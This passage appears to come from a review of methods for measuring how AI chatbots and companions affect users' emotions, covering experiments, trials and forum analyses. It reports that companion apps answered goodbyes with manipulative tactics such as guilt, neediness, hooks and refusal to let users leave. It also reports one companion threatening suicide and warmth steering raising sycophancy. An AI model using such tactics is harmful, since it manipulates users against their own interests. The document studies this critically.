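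As with ratings, researchers randomly vary what the AI says just before participants make a choice, then compare the groups. For example, in the four-week UK trial in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), participants could give up some of their time to say goodbye to their AI. Researchers testing for manipulation have recorded whether participants signed petitions, donated money or invested.

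A difference between the groups shows that the reply affected behaviour, but it may not have done so through an emotion. People also stay out of politeness, for money or from habit. In a simple model, someone keeps chatting when

feeling + politeness + payment + habit > cost of staying

Random assignment makes payment and habit equal across groups, on average, but they don't simply cancel out as a shared error in a rating does. If researchers pay generously by the minute, nearly everyone will stay after either reply, even if the replies make them feel differently. Politeness is a bigger problem because it can depend on the reply, since it is ruder to walk away from a question than from a goodbye.

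The choice also has to come after the response. In three experiments from *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants imagined a series of events and chose each time whether to read a response from a person or an AI. They picked the person 57% to 62% of the time, yet rated the AI's responses higher. They chose before seeing each response, so their choices mainly show which source they preferred, not how the response made them feel.

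### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

The most detailed behavioural evidence is about what happens when a user tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied apps that offer friendship, romance or support from a chatbot, and mostly earn money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases. To check whether people say goodbye to chatbots, they first searched for 60 farewell expressions and found at least one in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two newer datasets. The share was above 50% in some of the longest conversations, though these also had more messages that could contain a match.

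The researchers then audited six popular apps, using GPT-4o to play the user. After four exchanges with each chatbot, GPT-4o sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers coded the replies to these farewells, 200 from each app, for emotional manipulation.

| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57.0% |
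| Replika | 62 | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

Across the first five apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative. The researchers had expected Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, to be an exception, and they found no manipulation in its 200 replies. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

The researchers identified six tactics. The most common, used in 34% of the manipulative replies, was to make users feel they were leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot (21%), pressed the user to answer (20%), hinted at something the user would miss (16%), described holding the user back (13%) or ignored the user's goodbye (3%). The percentages add up to more than 100 because some replies combined tactics.

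The two coders agreed almost perfectly, but they had developed the categories together from the same replies, and other people might classify them differently. On three of the apps, the researchers chose popular characters at random. Some of these apps let users create their own characters, so a possessive reply may reflect a character's description more than company policy. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether such replies result from training, developers' instructions or something else. The audit is also purely a process measure, because a language model received every reply.

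Some real users describe similar behaviour. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Most also shared excerpts from their chats. Their companions coaxed them to keep talking and claimed to need their care. One companion threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The researchers recruited some participants because they had posted publicly about their experiences, so the study can't show how common such behaviour is.

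### Do the tactics keep people talking?

De Freitas and colleagues tested five of the tactics in an experiment with 1,161 adults. Each participant chatted for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 chatbot called Jessie, then chose one of three farewells to send. Jessie answered with one of six replies, assigned at random. Participants could then click a button to end the conversation or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

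| Jessie's reply | Messages sent afterwards | Words written | Seconds stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye ("Goodbye and take care") | 0.23 | 2.5 | 16 |
| Hook ("I want to say one more thing") | 3.60 | 17.4 | 98 |
| Restraint ("No, you're not going") | 1.59 | 16.1 | 63 |
| Pressure to answer ("You're just going to leave?") | 1.46 | 13.8 | 55 |
| Leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?") | 0.98 | 10.5 | 43 |
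| Neediness ("Please don't leave, I need you!") | 0.93 | 9.9 | 42 |

All five tactics increased all three measures by a statistically significant amount compared with the neutral goodbye. The paper's headline result, that manipulative farewells increased engagement by up to 14 times, comes from the number of messages people sent after the hook. The increase is so large partly because hardly anyone writes again after a neutral goodbye. If the neutral group had averaged 0.46 messages instead of 0.23, the increase would have been only about 7 times, although the hook would still have added more than three messages. In absolute terms, which are easier to interpret, the hook added about 3.4 messages, averaging roughly five words each, and kept people 82 seconds longer.

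The hook was also the least openly emotional of the five tactics. Jessie mentioned one more thing without saying what it was, so anyone who wanted to know had to send at least one message. An unemotional line such as "Before you go, there is one more instruction" might have worked just as well. The neutral reply closed the conversation while the hook left it open, so the experiment can't separate the effect of leaving it open from the effect of any emotion.

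In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the hook worked about equally well after a 5-minute chat and a 15-minute one, so it evidently doesn't depend on a bond between user and chatbot. But neither chat resembles months of daily use, and a plea that failed to make people new to the chatbot feel guilty might work on someone who loves it.

### Why people stayed

After the first experiment, participants rated how angry, curious and guilty they had felt just after Jessie's reply, and how enjoyable it had seemed to continue. The researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a third variable. For curiosity, the calculation is

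indirect effect = (rise in curiosity caused by the reply) × (extra messages per point of curiosity)

Curiosity accounted for part of the hook's effect on messages, words and time. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages and words after every tactic but not for the extra time, which suggests that angry participants sent brief retorts. The researchers found no significant role for guilt or enjoyment.

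These explanations rest on self-reports that people gave after they stayed or left. Someone who stayed to hear Jessie's "one more thing" could easily conclude afterwards that they were curious, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers came up with plausible reasons for their choices. The second half of the calculation is also only correlational, because the researchers randomly assigned the replies but not the curiosity. People who are generally more curious may also be more talkative.

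In the second experiment, curiosity after the 15-minute chats averaged 68 out of 100 with the hook and 52 with a neutral goodbye. Enjoyment was nearly the same, at 57 and 58. Since the replies were assigned at random, the hook probably made people more curious without making the conversation seem more enjoyable. Yet curiosity accounted for only 0.25 to 0.30 of a message in the mediation analysis. If the hook's total effect was close to the 3.4 messages of the first experiment, the curiosity ratings explain less than a tenth of it. Politeness, the unfinished conversation or curiosity that the ratings missed could explain the rest.

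Two of the researchers coded 250 conversations from the first experiment, 50 for each tactic, in which people had kept writing after Jessie's reply. About 75% of these people restated that they wanted to leave. About 43% answered politely, 31% showed curiosity and 15% reacted negatively, and some fit more than one description. Restraint drew the most pushback, including "Are you threatening me?" When engagement is measured by counting messages, a reply like this counts the same as a request to hear more.

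Even the coding can't fully separate curiosity from other motives. Everyone in the sample who had received the hook was coded as curious, often for writing something like "Sure what is it?", but a polite person with no interest in the answer might write the same thing.

Payment is a less likely explanation. Participants earned $3 plus 17 cents for each extra minute, but nobody knew about the bonus until afterwards. Some may still have assumed Jessie's "one more thing" was part of the job, even though the instructions said they could leave after her reply.

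The tactic that kept people longest also seems to carry little risk of driving them away. In another experiment, 1,137 adults read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The hook scored 43 out of 100, about the same as a neutral reply (46), whereas restraint scored 74. People rated the hook as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but apparently not by enough to put them off. They were only imagining themselves as users, so real customers might react differently. Still, a company that tracked only whether users wanted to quit could easily overlook the tactic that was most effective at keeping them.

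### Emotional language and donations

Donations are an attractive measure because they cost the giver money. Genç, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion in Pixels and Prose*, had 344 people chat for three minutes with an optimistic or pessimistic AI agent that was raising money for an invented wildlife charity. Some participants first saw an AI-generated picture of polar bears in happy or distressing circumstances.

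People who met the optimistic agent reported more pleasant feelings and more trust in it. They gave an average of €5.42 out of €10, while those who met the pessimistic agent gave €4.82, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Donations were highest among people who saw no picture and lowest among those who saw the distressing one. The researchers suggest that people may have resisted what looked like an attempt to play on their emotions.

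The study was too small to rule out a modest effect of the agent's tone. Individual donations had a standard deviation of about €3.60, so a 60-cent gap is an effect of roughly d = 0.17. Detecting it reliably would take about 580 people per group (by the formula in the section on bodily signals), and this study had about 172.

*The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, assigned 360 people to eight agents. Each agent was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Donations did not differ significantly among the eight agents (p = 0.07), or between emotional and rational ones. Pessimistic agents lowered people's ratings of how positive they felt by 1.85 points and seemed less trustworthy and competent, but they received slightly larger donations than optimistic agents (p = 0.05). The earlier study found a difference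 in the opposite direction.

The follow-up also shows why a donation is a poor guide to how someone feels. Across its participants, each extra point of valence went with a donation about €0.52 larger. If better feelings had caused the larger donations, pessimistic agents should have reduced giving by about €0.96 per person (1.85 × €0.52). Instead, donations rose slightly. Perhaps generous people enjoyed the conversation more whichever agent they met. The researchers suggest that people saddened by the agent may have given money to cheer themselves up, though they didn't test this. If both explanations are partly right, a large donation could come from either a good mood or a bad one.

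In both studies, participants chose how much of an imaginary €10 to give to a fictional charity. Genç and colleagues argue that differences between groups should still resemble those with real money, even if people would give less overall when the money was real. That may be true of persuasive arguments, but politeness probably has more influence when people aren't giving away real money. *Will you donate money to a chatbot?* (2024), an experiment with 76 people, compared emotional with logical appeals by measuring stated willingness to donate, which is a form of self-report.

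### Hesitation

Response times are sometimes called implicit measures because people reveal something without having to describe it. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) measured them in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, a study in which 85 people interacted with a small humanoid robot called Nao. A hidden experimenter controlled the robot as it planned a week's activities and played a question game with each participant. Afterwards, a voice over a loudspeaker told participants that they could switch the robot off if they liked. The robot then begged about half of them not to and said that it was scared.

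Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the plea left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't. Among those who tried to switch it off, people who had heard the plea hesitated for an average of 10.0 seconds, and the others for 4.7.

The extra five seconds are not clearly a measure of pity, because people hesitated longer after the plea when it came from the robot they liked less. They took 14.4 seconds if the robot had been businesslike earlier and only 6.2 seconds if it had been chatty and personal. The researchers suspect that an emotional outburst clashed with the impression people had formed of a machine focused on its task, in which case surprise would explain the longest delays better than affection does.

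The average also excludes everyone who left the robot on, including people who may have felt the most pity. The reasons people gave in writing for doing so included compassion, curiosity and fear of doing something wrong. Hesitation times can show that people felt conflicted, but not why. *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, which timed how long people hesitated before getting up to hit a robot, argues for more open questions in this kind of research.

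### When a choice is evidence of an emotion

To rule out politeness, researchers need a comparison reply that calls for an answer just as strongly but has little emotional content. In an invented example, people send an average of 0.2 messages after a plain goodbye, 1.2 after "Before you go, shall I save this chat?" and 1.5 after a needy plea. The plea adds 1.3 messages over the goodbye but only 0.3 over the question. Researchers should also count repeated goodbyes separately, because a person who writes "I really have to go" is trying to leave.

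Payment is easier to deal with, because researchers can tell participants in advance that their fee is fixed and that they may leave at once without losing it. The choice should then require participants to give up their own time or real money they could otherwise keep, since giving up a small real amount is better evidence than giving up a large imaginary one.

Habit matters most when the measure is whether people return. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that word games were more habit-forming than a companion chatbot four weeks after the end of the three-week trial that compared them. People can evidently return to something every day without being attached to it as they might be to a companion. Habit is the likelier explanation when someone opens an app at the same hour whether its last reply was warm or flat, but it can't by itself explain why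 more people would return the day after a randomly assigned warm reply.

Even with these controls, researchers would know only that a reply had some emotional effect. To identify the emotion, they could ask a random half of participants about their feelings before the choice, so that staying or leaving can't affect their answers. Comparing the two halves' choices would show whether the question itself changed what people did, as in Solomon's design. Researchers could also set up choices in which different emotions should lead to different actions. For example, if the chatbot immediately revealed its "one more thing", someone who was merely curious would have no more reason to stay, but someone who felt guilty about leaving would still find it hard to go.

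## Follow-up over weeks and natural experiments

Some effects of a chatbot take weeks to appear. The bereaved woman might be touched the first time it asks about her father but find the question tiresome by the tenth, a change psychologists call habituation. She might grow attached to the chatbot and miss it when the app is down, or rely on it so much that she puts off decisions until she has asked it. It could also replace other contact, if she tells it about her day and stops ringing her sister.

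Habituation and attachment can also have opposite effects. Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure something gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out. The two usually rise and fall together, but heavy gamblers may crave a game they no longer enjoy. If chatbots had a similar effect, enjoyment ratings would fall while dependence grew, and a researcher with only those ratings would conclude that users were losing interest.

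### Four weeks with a warm or a cold AI

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues looked for this split in the UK trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited 2,028 adults, representative of the UK population by age, gender and race, to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered follow-up questions about a month later.

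All of them talked to Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, which the researchers had made warmer or colder by a method called steering. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers collected thousands of pairs of replies, one friendly and personal, the other formal and distant. From these they worked out a fixed list of numbers, v, that made friendly replies more likely when they added it at one layer of the model, and distant replies more likely when they subtracted it:

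new internal state = original internal state + λv

The multiplier λ sets the dose. Each participant was randomly assigned a model with λ at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The model behaved normally at 0, and at 1 it joked, expressed feelings and claimed experiences of its own. In a separate test, 297 people rated the model as steadily more sociable and humanlike as λ increased, and its replies stayed coherent.

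Written instructions could also make a chatbot warmer, but users can persuade it to stop following them. When simulated users asked for a different style, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25. That test used stronger steering (λ of ±1.5) than the trial did.

Steering the model to be warmer also made it more sycophantic. Its sycophancy score rose from 37% to 89% between the two extremes that Kirk and colleagues tested, so people who preferred the warm models may partly have liked being agreed with. The main comparison is between the two warm versions and the two cold ones, which were colder than the ordinary model. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 sits at about λ = 0.28, so few people would meet anything like the cold versions in daily life.

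Participants gave all the ratings below on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm minus cold, average | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | Gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | Gap stayed about the same |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell with all versions, faster with warm ones |
| Sadness that the week's chats were over | +6.0 | Rose with all versions, faster with warm ones |
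| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 (at the end) | Measured only at the start and end |

The warm models' ratings for being engaging fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month. The cold models' ratings rose by 0.19 points per session, so slightly more than half of the narrowing between them came from people getting used to a cold AI. A company that chose between the two after one conversation would have overestimated the warm version's long-term advantage by a factor of nearly three.

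The researchers measured the rise in sadness, which they call separation distress, by agreement with one statement: "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." Most of the increase came in the final week, when the statement meant something different because the conversations were about to finish for good. That is a reasonable time to look for attachment, but an increase concentrated there looks less like a steady build-up. The faster rise with warm models was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

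To see whether liking and wanting diverged within individuals, the researchers fitted a trend line to each person's ratings. For 23% of participants, sadness rose while liking fell, which the researchers describe as a signal of dependency. That percentage is hard to interpret alone. Liking fell for 41% of participants and sadness rose for 68%, so if the two trends were unrelated, 28% would show the pattern by chance (0.41 × 0.68). The percentage also reflects only the direction of each trend, so someone whose sadness rose by one point counts the same as someone whose sadness rose by forty.

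The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm model instead of a cold one, and for every 11 who discussed emotional topics with a warm model instead of politics with a cold one.

None of this came with a measurable benefit to wellbeing. The researchers combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, wellbeing and social contact into scores for emotional and social health. Emotional health was the same with warm and cold models, with a difference of 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). The difference in social health was 0.04 and not significant. These intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but very small average effects over a month. Warm models lifted people's mood 2.5 points more than cold models just after a chat, but this advantage also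 faded.

People assigned to discuss their emotions ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to discuss government policy (−0.06 standard deviations). The researchers suspect a missed benefit more than a direct harm. Compared with people who had only one session, the policy group improved by 0.09, while the emotional group hardly changed. The reported confidence interval for that improvement, 0.08 to 0.25, isn't centred on 0.09, so one of these numbers is probably a misprint. More importantly, people were not randomly assigned to have one session or twenty, so although the trial shows that warmth made no difference to wellbeing, it can't show whether a month of daily chats is better or worse than none.

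### Saying goodbye

Nearly every sign of wanting in the trial was self-reported, including sadness, reliance on the AI and plans to seek AI companionship. Participants were also paid to chat on a fixed schedule, so how much they chatted is weak evidence of how much they wanted to. Kirk and colleagues therefore added a behavioural test. After the last questionnaire, they told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to their AI or finish at once. The fee was the same either way, so participants who said goodbye spent unpaid time doing it.

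Forty-four per cent chose to say goodbye. Their separation distress averaged 65.6, compared with 35.9 among those who left without doing so, a large gap that suggests the rating and the choice reflect something in common. People rated their sadness before they chose, so unlike the participants who explained their decisions after chatting with Jessie, they couldn't adjust the rating to fit what they had done. But the rating could still have influenced the choice, because someone who has just told a researcher that they are sad to see the AI go may feel that leaving without a word would be inconsistent.

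The test gives much weaker support to the idea that warmth causes attachment. On average, warm and cold models did not differ significantly in how many people said goodbye (p = 0.39), because goodbyes were most common with the moderately warm model but also fairly common with the coldest one. People who said goodbye to the coldest model are unlikely to have done so because it was affectionate. They may have been polite, or curious whether it would soften at the end. Some may have been disappointed, since 15.8% of them felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions.

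The curve for goodbyes across all five doses was statistically significant and peaked at the same moderate warmth as sadness and enjoyment. This is some evidence that the moderately warm model produced real attachment. A test of only whether goodbyes increased with warmth would have missed this peak.

The researchers also compared the two exposure groups and described people as twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after one session. They based this on an odds ratio of 2.02, but doubling the odds is a smaller change than doubling the likelihood. If 44% of the month-long group said goodbye, the odds were 44 to 56. Halving those odds gives about 28% for the one-session group, so goodbyes were roughly one and a half times as common after a month.

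Dropout explains little of that gap. About 9% of those who started the month-long trial left early, and even if none of them would have said goodbye, the 44% would only fall to about 40%. But the trial didn't assign people to the groups at random, and the groups differed in more than attachment. People normally mark the end of something like a month of daily sessions, and might say goodbye even to a driving instructor they didn't especially like. A better test would randomly assign people to one session or twenty, and let half of them say goodbye to the researchers instead of the AI.

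### When a company changes the chatbot

Researchers can't take away an AI companion that someone has loved for two years to see what happens, but companies sometimes withdraw one for their own reasons. This is a natural experiment, in which something outside the researchers' control changes the product for many people at once, and researchers compare what happened before and after.

Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, describes a recent study in which Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues examined two such events. In February 2023, Replika's companions abruptly stopped engaging in erotic roleplay. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which many users found colder. The researchers collected 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, covering the 30 days before and after each change. The share of negative posts rose from 13%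 to 38% on the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forums. Among posts that expressed a loss of attachment, about 20% on the Replika forums and 15% on the ChatGPT forums also mentioned mental health, in words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

An earlier study, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), covers the Replika change in more detail. Italy's data protection authority had ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to children. Replika then removed erotic roleplay worldwide. Companions that had flirted the day before now answered with "let's change the subject". Forum moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines, and in late March the company offered longer-standing users their old companions back.

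The researchers analysed 12,793 posts from January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13% of the total) to 63 (0.65%). Posts with the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321.

A simple before-and-after comparison would credit the update with anything else that changed in February. So the researchers subtracted the change over the same weeks a year earlier, a method called difference-in-differences:

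effect = (after − before, 2023) − (after − before, 2022)

The daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points in 2023 and fell by 1 point in 2022, which gives an effect of 12 points. A comparison with a later, unrelated Replika update gave 15 points. These comparisons make it unlikely that the season or a general dislike of updates explains the result. Two of the researchers also read 100 posts that the software had labelled as sad. They found explicit sadness in 65 and linked it to changes in the companion in 60 of those.

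The size of the effect is less certain. The daily counts in the 2024 paper imply that the share of negative posts rose by 13 points, from about 25% before the update to 38% after it. The later study covers the same event and nearly the same weeks, but reports a rise of 25 points, from 13% to 38%. The difference probably comes from the software that sorted the posts or from the choice of posts.

A bigger problem is that the people who post are not typical users, and the update changed who was posting. The forums went from about 93 posts a day to 374. Even if the usual 93 posts stayed exactly as negative as before, the whole rise in negativity would appear if 42% of the 281 extra posts were negative. Some of those posts surely came from people the update had upset, but they can't show how an ordinary user felt. Only 3,784 people posted in those two months, when the researchers estimated that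 Replika had millions of active users. De Freitas told Boles he would expect a milder reaction from the average person. Researchers could reduce the problem by comparing each person's posts before and after the update, though people who never post would still be missing.

It is also unclear how long the distress lasted. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of research on relationships with chatbots, reports that the negative reaction lasted nearly a month. But the data ended on 28 February, 25 days after the update, so the reaction may have lasted much longer. If it faded later, that wouldn't prove that people had recovered, because the most upset users might have left the forum.

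People who post about an update may also want the company to reverse it, which gives them a reason to describe their distress as vividly as possible. After OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, users campaigned under the hashtag #keep4o to get it back, and some described grief. "I am in full grief mode today," wrote one user quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026). *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted more than 57,000 posts from the campaign by theme. Experiences with GPT-4o accounted for 15%, about the same as complaints about how OpenAI had responded, and another 11% concerned the campaign itself. Software that counts negative posts would also treat distress and milder complaints alike. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which collected Japanese and English comments from just after the switch, includes a user who cried all morning and another who merely thought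 the new model was worse at reasoning.

Updates also change more than one thing at once. Users called GPT-4o's successors cold and robotic, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which compares successive GPT models, disputes that explanation for their dissatisfaction. They may have missed a particular style or a familiar character. In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) found that users' reactions to losing a chatbot companion depended on whom they held responsible, how final the loss seemed and how human they considered the companion. Two people can therefore experience the same update quite differently.

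To isolate the cause, De Freitas and colleagues then asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update, and randomly varied what it did. People who imagined that their companion had turned cold scored 51 out of 100 on a measure of mourning, compared with 8 for those who imagined no change. The score was 39 when the company also offered the old version back. Random assignment shows that the imagined change caused the difference, but the experiment measured only what people expected to feel. The forum posts record real reactions, though their cause is uncertain. Since both point in the same direction, it is fairly safe to say that abrupt changes distress some attached users, but it remains unknown how many or how badly.

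### Starting to use a companion

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied what happens after people start using an AI companion. They compared the Reddit posts of 1,984 Replika users in the year before and the year after each person first posted in a Replika forum. Since nobody was assigned to use Replika, the researchers matched these users with similar Reddit users who posted about chatbots such as ChatGPT, about voice assistants, or about neither. They matched people on how often they posted, which words they used and how often their posts showed signs of loneliness or depression.

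Relative to the matched groups, the share of Replika users' posts that software classed as lonely rose by 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points, and the share classed as suicidal rose by 0.6 to 1.4 points. The loneliness gap was large in relative terms, at 63% to 106%, but nearly all of it arose because scores in the three comparison groups fell by 0.30 to 0.47. The Replika users' own loneliness score rose by only 0.03.

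The matching itself may have caused that fall. If Replika users are lonelier than most people, their matches will include some who were having an unusually lonely year and would return to normal the next. People who are always lonely would stay lonely, so the Replika users would seem to get worse by comparison even if the app did nothing.

Difference-in-differences controls for stable differences between people, but not for an event that leads someone both to download the app and to feel worse. For example, one of the 18 users Yuan and colleagues interviewed had turned to chatbots after losing a partner. The starting date is also uncertain, because some people had probably used Replika for months before they posted about it. Many people first posted during the uproar of February 2023, so some of the distress may have come from the update. The study is weak evidence that companions make people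 lonelier, but it is a good reason to run longer randomised trials.

### Usage logs, phones and health records

Companies hold usage logs, which don't depend on anyone choosing to post and show when people open an app, how long they stay and whether they come back. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that mental health risks from chatbots tend to build up over days or weeks, so researchers should study how a person's use develops instead of judging single replies. The warning signs it lists include compulsive use and disrupted sleep. A log could show both, for instance if the bereaved woman's chats grew from ten minutes after dinner to two hours at three in the morning. But it couldn't show whether the chatbot was keeping her awake or she was already awake from grief and using it for company.

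Following distressed users over time is more informative than counting them. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites OpenAI data showing signs of severe distress in over a million ChatGPT users. That total can't show whether the same people are distressed every week or whether they felt worse before they started chatting.

Logs also miss what users do outside the app. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), based on interviews, a survey and about 41,000 Reddit posts, found that when updates changed their companions, some users tried to recreate the old versions on other platforms. OpenAI's records would show these people as lost customers, though they may have been among the most attached users.

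*Behavioral Indicators of Loneliness* (2025) used phones to record university students' calls, messages, app use, typing, location and screen time over a 17-week semester. It then used the two weeks of data before each loneliness questionnaire to predict the score. The study didn't concern AI, but its method could help test whether AI use displaces human contact. If researchers randomly assigned people to a companion app or to word games, as in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, phone data could show whether the first group made fewer calls to friends, without relying on anyone's memory. Phone data is harder to use as a measure of loneliness, because a program trained to predict questionnaire scores will also learn to reproduce their errors, and fewer calls to a sister could mean that someone now visits her instead.

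Health records capture only serious harm, but clinicians write them for purposes other than chatbot research, so neither they nor their patients are trying to please a researcher. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". In 38 cases, chatbot use seemed to have caused harm, most often by worsening delusions. The notes also described patients who used chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms.

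Thirty-eight out of 54,000 is 0.07%, but this is not the rate of harm. Clinicians didn't routinely ask about chatbots, so the true number could be much higher. But a patient whose delusions were already worsening might have talked to a chatbot about them without being harmed. Such notes became more common over time, and Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, attributes part of the increase to greater awareness among staff. The researchers emphasise that they haven't shown cause and effect.

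### People who drop out

Studies that follow people over weeks lose some of their participants. If the people who quit are mostly those who felt worse, the average among those who stay can improve even when the average for everyone who started hasn't. The same can happen within a conversation when upset users leave early.

Random assignment doesn't fully solve this, because dropout can make the groups differ after they are formed. In the UK trial, 1,820 of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation reached the end, and dropout did not differ between versions of the AI. That is reassuring, but different kinds of people could still have left each group. People who find warmth creepy might quit a warm model, while those who hoped for company might quit a cold one. The people left in the warm group would then be unusually fond of AI, and their separation distress would look higher even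 if warmth had no effect.

Researchers can calculate how much missing participants could affect a result by assuming they all had extreme scores. If 9% of a group is missing and the scale runs from 0 to 100, the missing people could all have scored 0 or all have scored 100, so the true average lies in a range 9 points wide. That is wider than the 6-point difference in separation distress, though such an extreme pattern is very unlikely. In the 28-day ChatGPT trial, 61% of those who enrolled did not finish, so the same assumption gives a range covering 61% of the scale. The differences reported in that trial were around 1% or 2% of the scale.

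To narrow the limits, researchers need information about the people who dropped out. They can compare these people's early answers with those of people who stayed, and pay a random sample of the dropouts to complete one last questionnaire. If the woman stops opening the app in the second week, researchers could call her briefly to find out whether she felt better, found the chatbot upsetting or went to stay with her sister.

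## Where the kinds of evidence agree and disagree

Suppose the bereaved woman rates a reply as comforting, but her skin conductance jumps as she reads it and she closes the app a minute later. Before deciding which measure to trust, a researcher should know how closely feelings, expressions and bodily reactions usually change together. Psychologists call this coherence and have studied it mostly by showing people films.

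### Feelings, faces and bodies

In *The tie that binds?*, Mauss, Levenson and colleagues (2005) recorded people's feelings, facial behaviour and bodily responses second by second during a film that amused and saddened them. Facial behaviour followed feelings closely, while bodily responses were only modestly related to either. Facial behaviour and bodily responses were more closely related in people who felt more intensely amused, but not in those who felt more intensely sad.

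The correlations were calculated within each person, which can give the opposite result from comparing people's averages. Suppose one viewer rates her sadness as 2, 4 and 6 at three points in a film while her heart rate goes from 80 to 82 to 84. Another rates his as 4, 6 and 8 while his heart rate goes from 60 to 62 to 64. Sadness and heart rate rise together in both viewers. But the sadder viewer has the lower heart rate, so a researcher who compared only their averages would conclude that the two measures disagree.

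Mauss, Zerwas and colleagues (2024), in *Coherence of emotional response systems*, reviewed nine studies that compared responses within individuals and allowed for delays between them. In the American studies, feelings had an average correlation of 0.49 with behaviour (range 0.13 to 0.74) and 0.28 with bodily signals (range 0.09 to 0.43). A study in Cyprus found correlations of 0.30 for behaviour and 0.20 for bodily signals. One in Japan found 0.30 for behaviour but 0.53 for bodily signals, perhaps because its participants reported arousal, while those in the other eight reported valence or particular emotions.

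Even these figures may be too high, because the review ignored minus signs when it averaged the correlations. If the true correlations were all zero and the estimates scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average would still be about 0.16. The review also recommends sliding one recording up to ten seconds either way and keeping the highest correlation, which favours chance matches. It suggests a stricter comparison that pairs one person's ratings with another person's heartbeat. Any correlation between these mismatched recordings comes from watching the same film.

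Ratings and bodily signals agree more when the signal suits the feeling being measured. In one study that the review cites, 44 Austrian students watched 15 film clips. Their arousal ratings correlated at 0.57 with brief skin responses but only 0.11 with heart rate, and their valence ratings correlated at 0.22 with the skin responses. *Exploration of Emotion Dynamics Sensing Using Trapezius EMG and Fingertip Temperature* also found that skin conductance was associated with arousal and facial muscle activity with valence.

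Other studies found weaker links between self-reports and bodily responses. *Association Between Sensation Seeking and Fear Response* detected no correlation between reported fear and bodily responses to virtual heights. A review of research on learning, *Detecting Emotions through Electrodermal Activity in Learning Contexts*, describes 90-minute study sessions in which bodily arousal and self-reports agreed 41.3% of the time. In *Accessible Neurobehavioral Anger-Related Markers for Vulnerability to Post-Traumatic Stress Symptoms*, men watched a film that made them angry, then rated their anger during a second viewing. The ratings had a correlation of 0.12 with their heart rate during the first viewing.

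Yet in the anger study, both measures were higher on average in the film's high-anger period than in its low-anger period. Two measures can agree about which experience is more upsetting even if they barely correlate from moment to moment. So weak coherence is a bigger problem for a chatbot that tries to read one user's feelings than for an experiment that compares the average effects of two chatbots.

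### Why agreement is weak

Part of the explanation is noise. The psychologist Charles Spearman showed in 1904 that random error shrinks correlations, an effect called attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that doesn't come from random error. Suppose feelings and heart rate have a true correlation of 0.5, the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8 and a short heart recording has a reliability of 0.4. A researcher would observe

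0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 0.28

which happens to match the review's average for feelings and bodily signals. With these reliabilities, even a perfect true correlation would appear as only 0.57.

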